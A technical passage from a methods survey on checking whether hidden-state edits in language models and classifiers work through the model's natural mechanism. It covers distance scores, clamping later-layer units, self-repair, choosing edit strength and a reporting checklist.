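| In-range | They drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its natural range, so that only the combination is unnatural |

Liu and Chen label an edit by running it once with the pathways on and once with them off. The edit is a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer but the decision flips when the pathways are off.

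There are two tasks. In the subject–verb agreement task, the model has to continue phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". In the gender task, it has to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The edits come in several types:

- patches that replace the whole hidden state
- mean-difference edits, at strengths from 0 to 5
- directions from distributed alignment search on the original model, at various strengths and sometimes mixed with a random natural direction
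- directions from the same search on the model with planted pathways
- a restricted search that cannot use the site's 32 leading principal components or the direction found on the original model

The restricted search deliberately excludes some directions. If those directions contain the genuine signal, any success must come from somewhere else. The study covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 edits.

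Searches that reward only the correct output often found the planted pathways. On the gender task, when any of the first three families was present, 81–100% of the unrestricted search's successes got more than half of their decision margin from a pathway. The share was 6–25% for in-range pathways. On the agreement task it was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a learned direction is part of the model's own mechanism.

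### Distance scores among successful edits

The most relevant test uses only edits that produced the intended answer. It checks whether a score ranks edits that worked through the wrong mechanism above those that worked through the right one. The table gives the lowest and highest average AUROC across the four families.

| Model | Task | Nearest neighbour | Local principal components | Mahalanobis |
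|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.35–0.46 | 0.60–0.73 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.37–0.47 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.25–0.38 | 0.44–0.69 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.47–0.53 | 0.47–0.54 | 0.45–0.50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.40–0.61 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.32–0.50 |
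| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.28–0.32 |

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance and the local residual scored below chance for every model and family, from 0.21 to 0.46. Neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. Mahalanobis distance was useful in GPT-2, close to chance in the Pythia models on the agreement task, and misleading in Qwen. Its best result, 0.82, is based on only 24 wrong-mechanism successes.

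An AUROC below 0.5 means that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the decision through a hidden pathway, while genuine successes often need a larger move. Suppose six edits have distances from 1 to 6. The three shortest are too weak to change the answer, the fourth succeeds through a hidden pathway, and the two longest succeed genuinely. The pathway edit has a larger distance than three of the other five edits, so the AUROC across all six is 0.6. Among the three successes, it has the smallest distance, so the AUROC is 0.

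The benchmark shows the same contrast. When Liu and Chen included failed edits, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84 for identifying edits that got more than half of their decision margin from a pathway. A score can look useful on a mixture of successes and failures but be misleading on the successes, which researchers cite as evidence. Reversing the score would not solve this, because it would raise the lowest AUROC from 0.20 to 0.80 but lower the highest from 0.62 to 0.38, and a researcher studying an ordinary model can't know which case applies.

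This also limits how reassuring a small distance can be. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports a contrast between adjacent token positions, which is evidence against general disruption. But neither that contrast nor the high cosine similarity rules out a hidden pathway that starts from one of the positions.

Results for individual configurations are noisy. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance among successes fell from 0.73 to 0.63. The low results for the local residual on the gender task are more dependable because they recurred with every random seed in the three larger models.

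The results also depend on how Liu and Chen built the pathways. They placed the thresholds just beyond the natural range and made the units strong, so a slight overshoot could change the answer. Distance scores would probably do better on pathways that respond only to very unusual states. The planted units are inactive on the benchmark prompts, which follow a few templates, but other text might activate them. Because Liu and Chen planted the pathways, the benchmark can't measure how often ordinary training creates similar ones.

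## Following the edit into later layers

Researchers have to run the later layers and compare their activity with natural runs to find out whether those layers respond unnaturally to an edited state. Grant and colleagues suggest a simple audit that lists the later units that an edit activates but natural inputs never do. In their four-number circuit, the audit identifies unit 3. However, an unusual unit may have no effect on the answer. Three fuller tests measure how strongly the later layers respond to an edit, how unusual their activity becomes, and how much of the answer depends on that activity.

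### Adding the departure to natural states

The first test, which Grant and colleagues call Algorithm 1, treats a departure as harmless if the later layers ignore it:

1. Find the natural states of the target class nearest to the edited state h′. Compute their mean μ and put their leading principal components in the columns of a matrix Q.
2. Project the edited state onto this local plane: h_proj = μ + QQᵀ(h′ − μ).
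3. Subtract to get the part outside the plane: v = h′ − h_proj.
4. Add v to each state x in a varied set of natural states, run the later layers ψ, and record Δ(x) = ‖ψ(x + v) − ψ(x)‖.
5. Call the departure harmless if the largest Δ(x) is within a chosen tolerance.

In the four-number circuit, the local plane is the line through the two class A states. The departure v is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for the edited B₁, which relies on the hidden unit, and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for the edited B₂, which doesn't. Adding these vectors to the four natural states changes the circuit's total by at most 0.5 for B₁ and 0.25 for B₂. The test therefore ranks the two edits correctly, but any tolerance below 0.25 flags both. B₂'s departure changes the output through unit 1, which natural states also use. Algorithm 1 detects that a departure has an effect, whether or not the effect takes a route that natural states use.

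The choice of natural states in step 4 also matters. If they all came from class B, the first departure would change nothing and the second would still change the total by 0.25, reversing the ranking. Grant and colleagues warn that the algorithm is approximate and can miss dormant changes, which appear only in contexts outside the test set.

### Distance in later layers

The second test measures distance in the layers after the edit. Liu and Chen compare each later feed-forward layer's activations at the final token with those from natural runs that gave the same answer. They keep the principal components that explain 99% of the variance in the natural activations, up to 256 components, and measure the relative size of the part of the edited run's activations that lies outside them. The score is the average over layers. A change to the hidden state that doesn't alter these later activations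 doesn't affect the score.

The result can depend on which layers the average includes, because a network may pull unnatural states back towards natural ones. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared natural states with synthetic states drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Mahalanobis distance is of little use for telling these groups apart, because it depends only on the mean and covariance, but later layers usually made the natural states moderately longer and often made the synthetic ones shorter. At the best layer, a threshold on this growth separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model.

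As the synthetic states passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of natural states. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. If they are right, a state can look ordinary near the end of the network even though it caused unnatural activity in earlier layers. This is a reason to plot the distance layer by layer as well as average it.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, measures a downstream distance between whole sets of states. If an SAE feature is active on a share p of reference states and a share q of edited ones, its contribution is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

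j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The total adds up j over all features. Morise tracked it at several layers between 16 and 31 of Llama-3.1-8B after a single-layer edit, and again at the next token. Because it treats each feature separately, this distance misses edits that make features occur in unnatural combinations while leaving their individual frequencies unchanged.

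### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Neither of these tests measures how much of the answer depends on unnatural activity. Liu and Chen's Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) estimates this by removing that activity and rerunning the network. It applies to a choice between two answers, such as "he" and "she", and uses the logit difference (LD), which is the raw score of one answer minus that of the other.

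1. On natural prompts, record the range of every later feed-forward unit at the final token, separately for each answer. The range runs from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
2. Run the network on the edited state and note its answer and LD.
3. Run it again, but clamp every later unit to its range for that answer, so that a value outside the range moves to the nearest end. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped output of the one before. Call the new logit difference LD_clamped.
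4. Compute

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD(x)|

where the median covers natural prompts x. An HPC of 1 means that the edited run lost as much of its decision margin as a typical natural run has in total.

The four-number circuit provides an example, with its total in place of LD. On class A states, unit 1 ranges from 0 to 0.25, unit 2 ranges from 0 to 0.5, and unit 3 is always 0. In the edited B₁, the units are 0, 0 and 0.5, so clamping sets unit 3 to 0 and the total falls from 0.5 to 0. The four natural totals are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, with a median of 0.125, so the HPC is 0.5/0.125 = 4. In the edited B₂, the units are 0.25, 0 and 0, all in range, so the HPC is 0. This edit therefore passes the test, although Algorithm 1 might flag it.

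Clamping can also hide a problem by adding support for the answer. Suppose a unit is always high when the network naturally answers "she", but an edit produces "she" while leaving that unit low. Clamping raises the unit, which may make up for some of the margin lost elsewhere.

Liu and Chen test four variants:

- The strict variant clamps only units that are active in fewer than 1% of natural runs with the same answer.
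- The loose variant, described above, clamps every unit.
- The class-wide projection first moves each layer's activations onto the principal components of natural runs with the same answer, then clamps them.
- The local projection does the same with the principal components of the 30 nearest natural activations.

The projections address combinations of values that are unnatural even though each value is ordinary. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a decision depends partly on h₁ − h₂, which is always zero on natural inputs. Changing h₂ from 1 to 3 while h₁ stays at 1 turns a decision of +1 into −1. If both coordinates naturally range from 1 to 3, clamping them to that range has no effect. Projecting the pair (1, 3) onto the line h₁ = h₂ gives (2, 2), which removes the unnatural contribution.

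### Results on the planted pathways

In Liu and Chen's small synthetic network, site distances flagged at least 93% of harmless null-space changes, Algorithm 1 flagged 4%, and HPC flagged none. The language models with planted pathways were a harder test. The table gives the lowest and highest average AUROC for detecting wrong-mechanism successes among successful edits, across all four models and both tasks. The first column of results covers the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, and the second covers the in-range ones.

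| Test | Single units leave their range | Only the combination is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Distance in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| HPC, strict | 0.51–1.00 | 0.48–0.58 |
| HPC, loose | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC, class-wide projection | 0.82–1.00 | 0.55–0.92 |
| HPC, local projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The comparison between the second and fourth rows supports the extra run. When Liu and Chen included failed edits, later-layer distance scored 0.86 to 0.99 on the first three families. Among successful edits, it was much less reliable than loose HPC, because activity can be unusual without determining the answer. The strict variant worked on the silent pathways but scored only 0.51 to 0.77 on the other two visible families, which act through neurons that are also active on natural inputs.

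The high scores in the first column are partly a result of how the edits are labeled. Clamping a silent planted unit to its natural range switches it off, which is nearly the same operation that Liu and Chen use to label the edits. They therefore treat the three visible families as a sanity check.

The averages also give every configuration equal weight. When Liu and Chen pooled the ranks from all configurations instead, loose HPC scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on the visible pathways in GPT-2's gender task. Part of this drop is an artefact, since even a perfect test can score below 1 when the pooled configurations have different shares of wrong-mechanism successes. Scores also fell when they repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, from 0.86 to 0.76 for loose HPC and from 0.72 to 0.51 for Algorithm 1.

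The in-range pathways are the more informative test, and projection helped with most of them:

| Model | Task | HPC, loose | HPC, local projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.65 | 0.75 |
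| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.63 | 0.85 |

On the three larger models, loose HPC ranged from 0.39 to 0.70. Local projection raised all of these scores, but Qwen's gender task stayed at chance and GPT-2's gender task hardly improved. The Qwen gender result comes from only 6 of 24 configurations, because the others had too few wrong-mechanism successes to score. A researcher with an ordinary model can't tell which row of the table applies, so a low HPC doesn't rule out a pathway of this kind.

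### Edits to unmodified models

HPC requires only natural prompts and the model, so Liu and Chen could also apply it to the four models without planted pathways. They counted a successful edit as reliant on out-of-range units if its loose HPC exceeded 1. They added the name-completion task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. For whole-state patches, mean-difference edits and distributed alignment search, at most 0.8% of successful edits counted as reliant for any model and task, and usually none did.

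The local principal-component residual at the site had an average rank correlation with HPC of between −0.15 and 0.21, so it was almost no use for predicting reliance. This is weaker evidence against distance scores than the benchmark results are, because hardly any of these edits relied on out-of-range activity, and so most of the variation in HPC was among small values.

The restricted search can't use the leading principal components or the direction that an ordinary search finds. With one component excluded, it succeeded on 24–33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues argued in their reply to Makelov and colleagues.

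Qwen2.5-7B gave a different result:

| Task | Components excluded | Successes | Successes with HPC above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1 | 154 | 49 (32%) |
| Agreement | 4 | 155 | 47 (30%) |
| Agreement | 32 | 55 | 2 (4%) |
| Gender | 1 | 71 | 10 (14%) |
| Gender | 4 | 69 | 8 (12%) |
| Name completion | 1 | 206 | 0 |

With one or four components excluded, all the suspect edits were at the final token, after layer 20. Whole-state patches and mean-difference edits at the same site produced none, and the ordinary search produced 2 among 808 successes. None of the suspect edits had an HPC above 1 under the strict variant, which means they drove normally active neurons beyond their usual range. Their local residuals at the site were 2.5 to 7 times as large as those of whole-state patches, so in this case a distance score would have correctly ranked them as more suspect than the patches.

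Liu and Chen call these edits candidates because, without a planted pathway, they cannot confirm that the mechanism is wrong. About two-thirds of the candidates still had an HPC above 1 with the class-wide projection, and about half did with the local one.

The near-zero rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that push single units out of their range. In the models with planted pathways, the same cut-off of 1 caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes of this kind, but at most 2.6% of those where only the combination of units was unnatural. The survey could therefore have missed nearly all cases of the second kind.

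### Training an edit to avoid hidden pathways

A downstream score can also guide the search for an edit. Liu and Chen added the later-layer distance to the objective of distributed alignment search in GPT-2, with a weight of 5. This penalty does not count departures that have no effect downstream, unlike Grant and colleagues' counterfactual latent loss, which keeps the edited state itself near natural ones.

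On the gender task, the penalty reduced the search's success rate from 94–98% to 87–89% for the three visible families. The share of successes that got more than half of their decision margin from a pathway fell from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%. Without the penalty, the search evidently used the planted shortcut even though a genuine direction worked almost as well.

The penalty was much less useful for the restricted search, which has no access to that genuine direction.

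| Pathway | Success rate without penalty | Success rate with penalty | Penalised successes that relied mainly on a pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 52.5% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Hijack | 66.0% | 17.0% | 100% |
| Distributed | 34.5% | 30.0% | 92.3% |

The penalty therefore helps a search choose a natural route over an unnatural one, but success is still poor evidence when no natural route is available. Liu and Chen tested it at only one site in one small model. As with Mahalanobis distance, researchers who use this score to choose an edit should check the result with a different test.

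### Self-repair

HPC assumes that clamping removes unnatural activity without changing the rest of the computation. But networks often compensate for such changes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of the network compensates when one attention head's output is replaced. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. They found that the repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's direct contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalisation step. Removing a head's contribution tends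 to shorten the hidden state, and rescaling the shorter state amplifies everything that remains.

Clamping the feed-forward units doesn't prevent this rescaling or stop attention heads from responding. If they restore some of the lost margin, HPC will be too low. Liu and Chen warn that it can also be too high. A later unit might cancel a side effect of the edit by leaving its natural range, and the clamp would block that correction. HPC would then count the lost margin as reliance on a hidden pathway.

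Compensation may be more predictable than it looks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the signal in one or two key neurons while four models judged statements true or false. They scaled the signal λ from its natural value (1) through neutral (0) to its value for the opposite answer (−1), and fitted the contribution of each later unit r with a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

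A negative slope γ_r means that the unit already opposes the signal in the normal network, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the response at intermediate values with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. But the response levelled off beyond λ = −1, so the formula is least dependable for edits that overshoot the natural range, which are also the most likely to trigger hidden pathways.

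Compensation also differs between models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they strengthened a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 but not in GPT-2, which is another reason to repeat the GPT-2 penalty experiment on other models before relying on it.

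### Computing cost and coverage

All three tests need a set of natural runs, which only has to be collected once. After that, later-layer distance takes the least compute because it uses activations that the edited run already produces. For each edit, HPC needs one extra run of the later layers per variant. Algorithm 1 needs one extra run for every natural state in its test set, which had 32 states in Liu and Chen's main experiments, though it can reuse the unmodified runs.

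This computation is manageable for models of this size. A configuration with 1,500 edits took 2–8 minutes for GPT-2 on a consumer graphics card or a laptop, and 2–12 minutes for the larger models on a single data-centre GPU. To save computation on the two largest models, Liu and Chen analysed only every second feed-forward layer after the site, which makes their survey of unmodified models less thorough.

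HPC covers only feed-forward units at the final token, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention or an earlier token. It also needs a small set of possible answers to define natural runs with the same output. A researcher who steers free-form text would first have to choose a decision to measure, such as the model's preference between two continuations.

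## Checking one concept edit from start to finish

### Three edits to the same hidden state

Suppose an X-ray classifier has hidden states with three features, each with a natural mean of 0. Feature x₁ tracks fluid in the lungs and x₂ tracks an enlarged heart. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the two findings usually occur together. Feature x₃ tracks image brightness. It is independent of the others, has a standard deviation of 0.1, and has no effect on the later layers. One later unit computes

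ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1.5)

On natural states, x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.45. If the states are Gaussian, the unit is active on only about one in 2,500 of them, so training had little opportunity to shape what happens when it switches on.

The classifier has missed some fluid, and its hidden state is (−1.5, −1.5, 0). A doctor wants to set x₁ to 1.5. Edit A changes only x₁. Edit B also raises x₂ to 1.2, and edit C makes the same changes as edit B and adds 1 to x₃. The table gives each state's Mahalanobis distance D and the value of the later unit.

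| State | Length of edit | Norm ratio | D | Percentile of D | Later unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited (−1.5, −1.5, 0) | – | – | 1.54 | 50th | 0 |
| Edit A (1.5, −1.5, 0) | 3.00 | 1.00 | 6.71 | Above 99.99th | 1.5 |
| Edit B (1.5, 1.2, 0) | 4.04 | 0.91 | 1.54 | 50th | 0 |
| Edit C (1.5, 1.2, 1) | 4.16 | 1.02 | 10.12 | Above 99.99th | 0 |

Edit C has the largest distance but is harmless because the later layers ignore the feature that makes it unusual. Only edit A activates the later unit, yet it is the shortest edit and leaves the norm unchanged. A check along the edit direction would miss it too, since x₁ is only 1.5 standard deviations from its mean. D detects the broken correlation in edit A but ranks edit A below edit C. Clamping the later unit to its natural range, from zero to the 99.9th percentile, would change only edit A.

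Edit B looks ordinary, but it also represents the patient as having an enlarged heart. That may suit a doctor who wants the state of a typical patient with fluid. If the doctor can see that the heart is small, the edit has replaced one mistake with another. A distance score can't determine whether the edit is right, because that depends on what the doctor wanted.

Another option is a compromise with x₁ at 1.5, where the unit stays silent as long as x₂ is at least 0. The state (1.5, 0, 0) has a D of 3.44, above the 5% cut-off of 2.80, so a strict distance limit would require x₂ to be at least 0.32. The later-layer test therefore permits a smaller change to the heart feature than the distance limit does.

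### What λ does in real probe edits

Laguna and colleagues edit hidden states with a concept probe. A larger λ gives more weight to agreement with the probe and less to closeness to the original state. Their synthetic test used data with 30 yes-or-no concepts and a network with 256 coordinates at the edited layer. When λ rose from 0.2 to 0.4, many edited states fell outside the range of the original states.

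Laguna and colleagues judged this from a plot of the first two principal components, without a distance score. The states at λ = 0.2 could therefore still be far out along the other 254 components, which the plot does not show. A plot of x₁ and x₂ would miss edit C's distance in the same way.

They also tried five values of λ from 0.2 to 3.2 on the synthetic data and on AwA2, a set of 37,322 animal photographs with 85 attributes. A larger λ improved the classifier's predictions more on both datasets. Their main experiments use 0.8, an average case chosen without tuning. The synthetic states had already visibly shifted at half that value, so the shift did not stop the edits from helping. But these edits inserted the true concept values, so a stronger edit also supplied more correct information. A user who is wrong about a concept would not get the same benefit from a large λ.

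The values 0.2 and 0.4 do not carry over to other networks. For one concept, a linear probe with weights w, cross-entropy loss and plain Euclidean distance, the edited state stops where the probe's probability for the desired value is

p = 1 − 1 / (λ‖w‖)

Each further unit the state moves adds 1 to the distance term and lowers the weighted probe loss at a rate of λ‖w‖(1 − p), so the optimum is where the two rates are equal. If the original state has a higher probability than the one at this optimum, or if λ‖w‖ is at most 1, the state doesn't move. Otherwise, doubling λ halves 1 − p at the optimum. If another network's hidden states are twice as long, its probe weights are half as large, so λ must be doubled to get the same result.

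#### Euclidean and cosine distance

Laguna and colleagues repeated the edits with cosine distance on four datasets, with ten random seeds each. On the synthetic data and AwA2, edits to the original networks helped visibly less than with Euclidean distance, and on AwA2 they slightly lowered the AUROC of the classifier's predictions. On two sets of chest X-rays, CheXpert (49,408 images) and MIMIC-CXR (54,276), edits to the original networks had not helped with Euclidean distance, so those sets are of little use for comparing the two distances.

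Laguna and colleagues suggest choosing the distance to suit the network's hidden states. The two versions may also have made edits of different sizes. Cosine distance never exceeds 2 and doesn't penalise changes in length, whereas Euclidean distance grows with the scale of the states. If λ stayed at its default of 0.8, the cosine version probably allowed larger edits. A fairer comparison would adjust λ until both versions had the same effect on the probe.

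#### The same edited states with a different outcome

Laguna and colleagues also fine-tuned the later layers on edited states, leaving the earlier layers and the probe fixed. This changed neither the edited states at a given λ nor their distance scores at the edited layer. Yet on MIMIC-CXR the edits went from useless to clearly helpful. How well a network handles an unusual state depends on whether its later layers have trained on similar ones. After such fine-tuning, the later layers have learned to process both natural and edited states, so it would be useful to compare an edited state with the edited training states as well as the natural ones.

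Laguna and colleagues warn that edits are likely to be spurious if the probe can't read the concepts accurately. Their linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on AwA2 but only 0.74 on MIMIC-CXR. A weak probe would not show up in a distance score, because an edit in a meaningless direction can end at an ordinary state.

### Later studies of probe edits

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well such edits change one concept without disturbing another. They edited the hidden state of the language model BERT at a missing verb, in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target concept was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject ("boy"), and the other concept was the number of the nearest noun ("keys").

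Several of the methods they tested resemble the edits of Laguna and colleagues. They train a nonlinear probe and follow its gradient, but keep every coordinate within ε of its original value, so ε is a hard limit where λ is a price. Separate validation probes then read the edited state. *Completeness* C is how closely the reading of the target concept matches the intended value, and *selectivity* S is how little the reading of the other concept changes. Both run from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean is the *reliability*:

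R = 2CS / (C + S)

The table gives results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD (repeated gradient steps) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep (moves the state across linear probes' boundaries) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP (removes the concept) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

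The gradient methods changed BERT's answers most when ε was larger than the value that made them most reliable. At that larger ε, they were almost perfectly complete but much less selective. A researcher who chose ε only by its effect on the answer would therefore have picked an edit that disturbed the other concept more. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12.

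Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on different sentences from the editing probes, and selected those sentences so that the two concepts were independent. This matters in the X-ray example because, with a correlation of 0.9 between fluid and heart size, a probe for fluid can score well by partly relying on heart size. An edit based on that probe will change both features, and will still look successful if the validation probe has the same flaw.

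Distance scores can help with a remaining weakness of validation probes. The probes are trained on natural states, so they must extrapolate when an edited state lies far from those. Canby and colleagues raise this as a possible reason why methods that remove a concept altogether score poorly, since no natural sentence has a subject without grammatical number.

A more recent method, *iLens* (2026), sets the edit's strength as a target probability, which is easier to interpret. It follows the gradient of a concept score to push the old concept towards a probability of 0.01 and then the new one towards 0.99. In the linear case above, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to λ‖w‖ = 100. It helps to check the scores of natural states that have the concept before using such a target. If they seldom exceed 0.9, a state edited to reach 0.99 would be unusual. When *iLens* edits several layers, it runs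 the model forward to each selected layer and recomputes the edit there, so every edited layer needs its own distance check.

### Choosing the edit strength

The X-ray example can show what happens as λ grows. Suppose the probe for fluid uses only x₁, with log-odds of 4x₁, so ‖w‖ is 4. The edit then changes only x₁.

| λ | Probe's probability of fluid | x₁ after the edit | D | Percentile of D | Later unit |
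|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 | −1.50 (no movement) | 1.54 | 50th | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.13 | 3.18 | 98th | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 3.85 | 99.8th | 0.20 |
| 1.6 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 4.33 | 99.97th | 0.42 |
| 3.2 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 4.76 | Above 99.99th | 0.62 |

No edit strength λ works here because the problem is the edit's direction. The unit switches on at x₁ = 0, where the probe's probability reaches 0.5, and D passes its 95th percentile even earlier.

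Now suppose the probe uses both features, with log-odds of 2x₁ + 2x₂. At λ = 3.2, the edited state is (0.52, 0.52, 0), the probability is 0.89, D is only 0.53 and the unit is inactive. But the edit has also raised x₂ by 2 standard deviations. The distance curve looks normal at every λ, so this side effect shows up only in the curve for other concepts.

Choosing λ therefore takes three curves on the same horizontal axis: the effect on the target, the distance percentile and the change in other outputs. Grant and colleagues' plot of accuracy and earth mover's distance against the weight of their new loss is a two-curve version. A workable procedure is:

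1. Set aside prompts for choosing the strength, separate from those used to fit the edit and those used for the final test.
2. Try values of λ that double each time. The length of a probe edit grows roughly with the logarithm of λ, so evenly spaced values waste effort at the top of the range.
3. Measure the target effect in the network's output. The probe's reading is no evidence of success, because λ determines it by design.
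4. Before looking at the results, decide how much change in other outputs is acceptable, and discard every λ that exceeds it.
5. Among the remaining values, take the smallest that achieves the required effect. If its distance percentile is high, run a later-layer test before rejecting it, since the edit may resemble C rather than A.
6. If no value remains, change the probe or the direction.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the first step to steering. It builds a preliminary steering vector from 180 training samples and uses another 120 to choose the strength, λ. Without such a split, λ may fit quirks of the test prompts, which would make the reported effect too large.

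A stronger edit does not always increase the target effect. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found that as steering strength increased, the number of revised answers rose to a single peak and then fell. In some settings, the paper did not use the best-scoring strength because that strength did worse on checks for side effects.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives a similar pattern for a simplified language model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. As the strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then declines. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it, so there is a range of strengths where the concept is prominent and the output is still varied. Beyond that range, the probability concentrates on a few tokens. The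 peaks also fall at different strengths for different prompts, so a strength that looks safe on average may be too strong for some of them. Plotting the worst tenth of prompts next to the average would reveal this.

Comparing two editing methods requires matching their strengths. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this by finding the strength at which each method's text has a given coherence, then comparing the methods' effects there. It searches by bisection, starting from the interval 0 to 10. Bisection works only if coherence falls steadily as strength rises, so a coarse plot of coherence against strength over the whole range is a sensible precaution.

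A direction that is sound at its natural size can also become unreliable when applied too strongly. Liu and Chen learned directions on unmodified models, then applied them at 0.2 to 4 times the natural swap in models with planted hidden pathways. When the pathways acted through single out-of-range units, 39–63% of the successes in the Pythia models on the gender task got most of their decision margin from a pathway. The directions could not have been learned to exploit pathways that were absent during the search, and Liu and Chen attribute these successes to overshoot.

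### A reporting template

Of the controls, random edits of the same size most often need careful design. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) draws a random direction for each pair of concepts, scales it to the length of the real edit, and applies it at the same layers and strength. Averaged over five seeds, the random edits succeeded much less often than the real ones in all four models.

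Those directions ignore the natural covariance, which can make them a misleading control, as in the tests of SAE errors. In the X-ray example, a random edit as long as edit B shifts brightness by a median of 20 standard deviations, which is far outside the natural range but has no effect. Such edits also activate the later unit 37% of the time, compared with about a fifth of the time for random edits that share the natural covariance. Reporting both controls shows how much the result depends on which one is used.

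*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds two controls that take little compute. The first is an edit that leaves the hidden state unchanged. If it changes the output, the editing code has a bug. The second is an edit towards the wrong target. If it still produces the intended answer, the original edit's effect is not specific to the concept.

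Measuring side effects requires inputs that the edit should not affect. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* applies each edit to an input about a third concept that the model had answered correctly, and counts how often the answer becomes wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's own method had a success score of 0.56 and a side-effect rate of 0.21. Averaging the hidden states of inputs had a success score of 0.16 and a side-effect rate of 0.06. The ratio of success to side effects is about 2.7 for both methods, so averaging may have fewer side effects only because its edit is weaker.

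The report should also include which natural prompts were used for the later-layer test. Liu and Chen estimated the natural ranges of later units on the same templated prompts that they edited, and they acknowledge that a held-out set would be stricter. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any departure that affects the later layers and testing the edit in several contexts.

| Item | What to report | Error it catches |
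|---|---|---|
| Reference set | Layer, token position, prompts, class and number of states; whether it excludes the original state and its near-copies | An edit that looks ordinary because the set is too broad, or strange because the set comes from the wrong place |
| Calibration | Percentile among held-out natural states, split by prompt; the same figure for the unedited state | A cut-off that flags natural states, or an edit that gets the blame for an input that was already unusual |
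| Two scores with different blind spots | For example, Mahalanobis distance and distance to the k-th neighbour, neither of them used to choose the edit | A departure that one score cannot detect, such as a broken correlation or a gap between clusters |
| Random edits of matched size | Results for several seeds, with and without the natural covariance; an empty edit and a wrong-target edit | An effect that any push of that length would produce |
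| Outcome measures | Target effect, change in other concepts and output quality, on new prompts and at neighbouring strengths | Success that comes with unwanted changes, or a strength that suits only the prompts used to choose it |
| One later-layer test | Later units outside their natural range, and how much of the answer remains after clamping them, in more than one context | A right answer through a hidden pathway, or a false alarm about a change that the network ignores |

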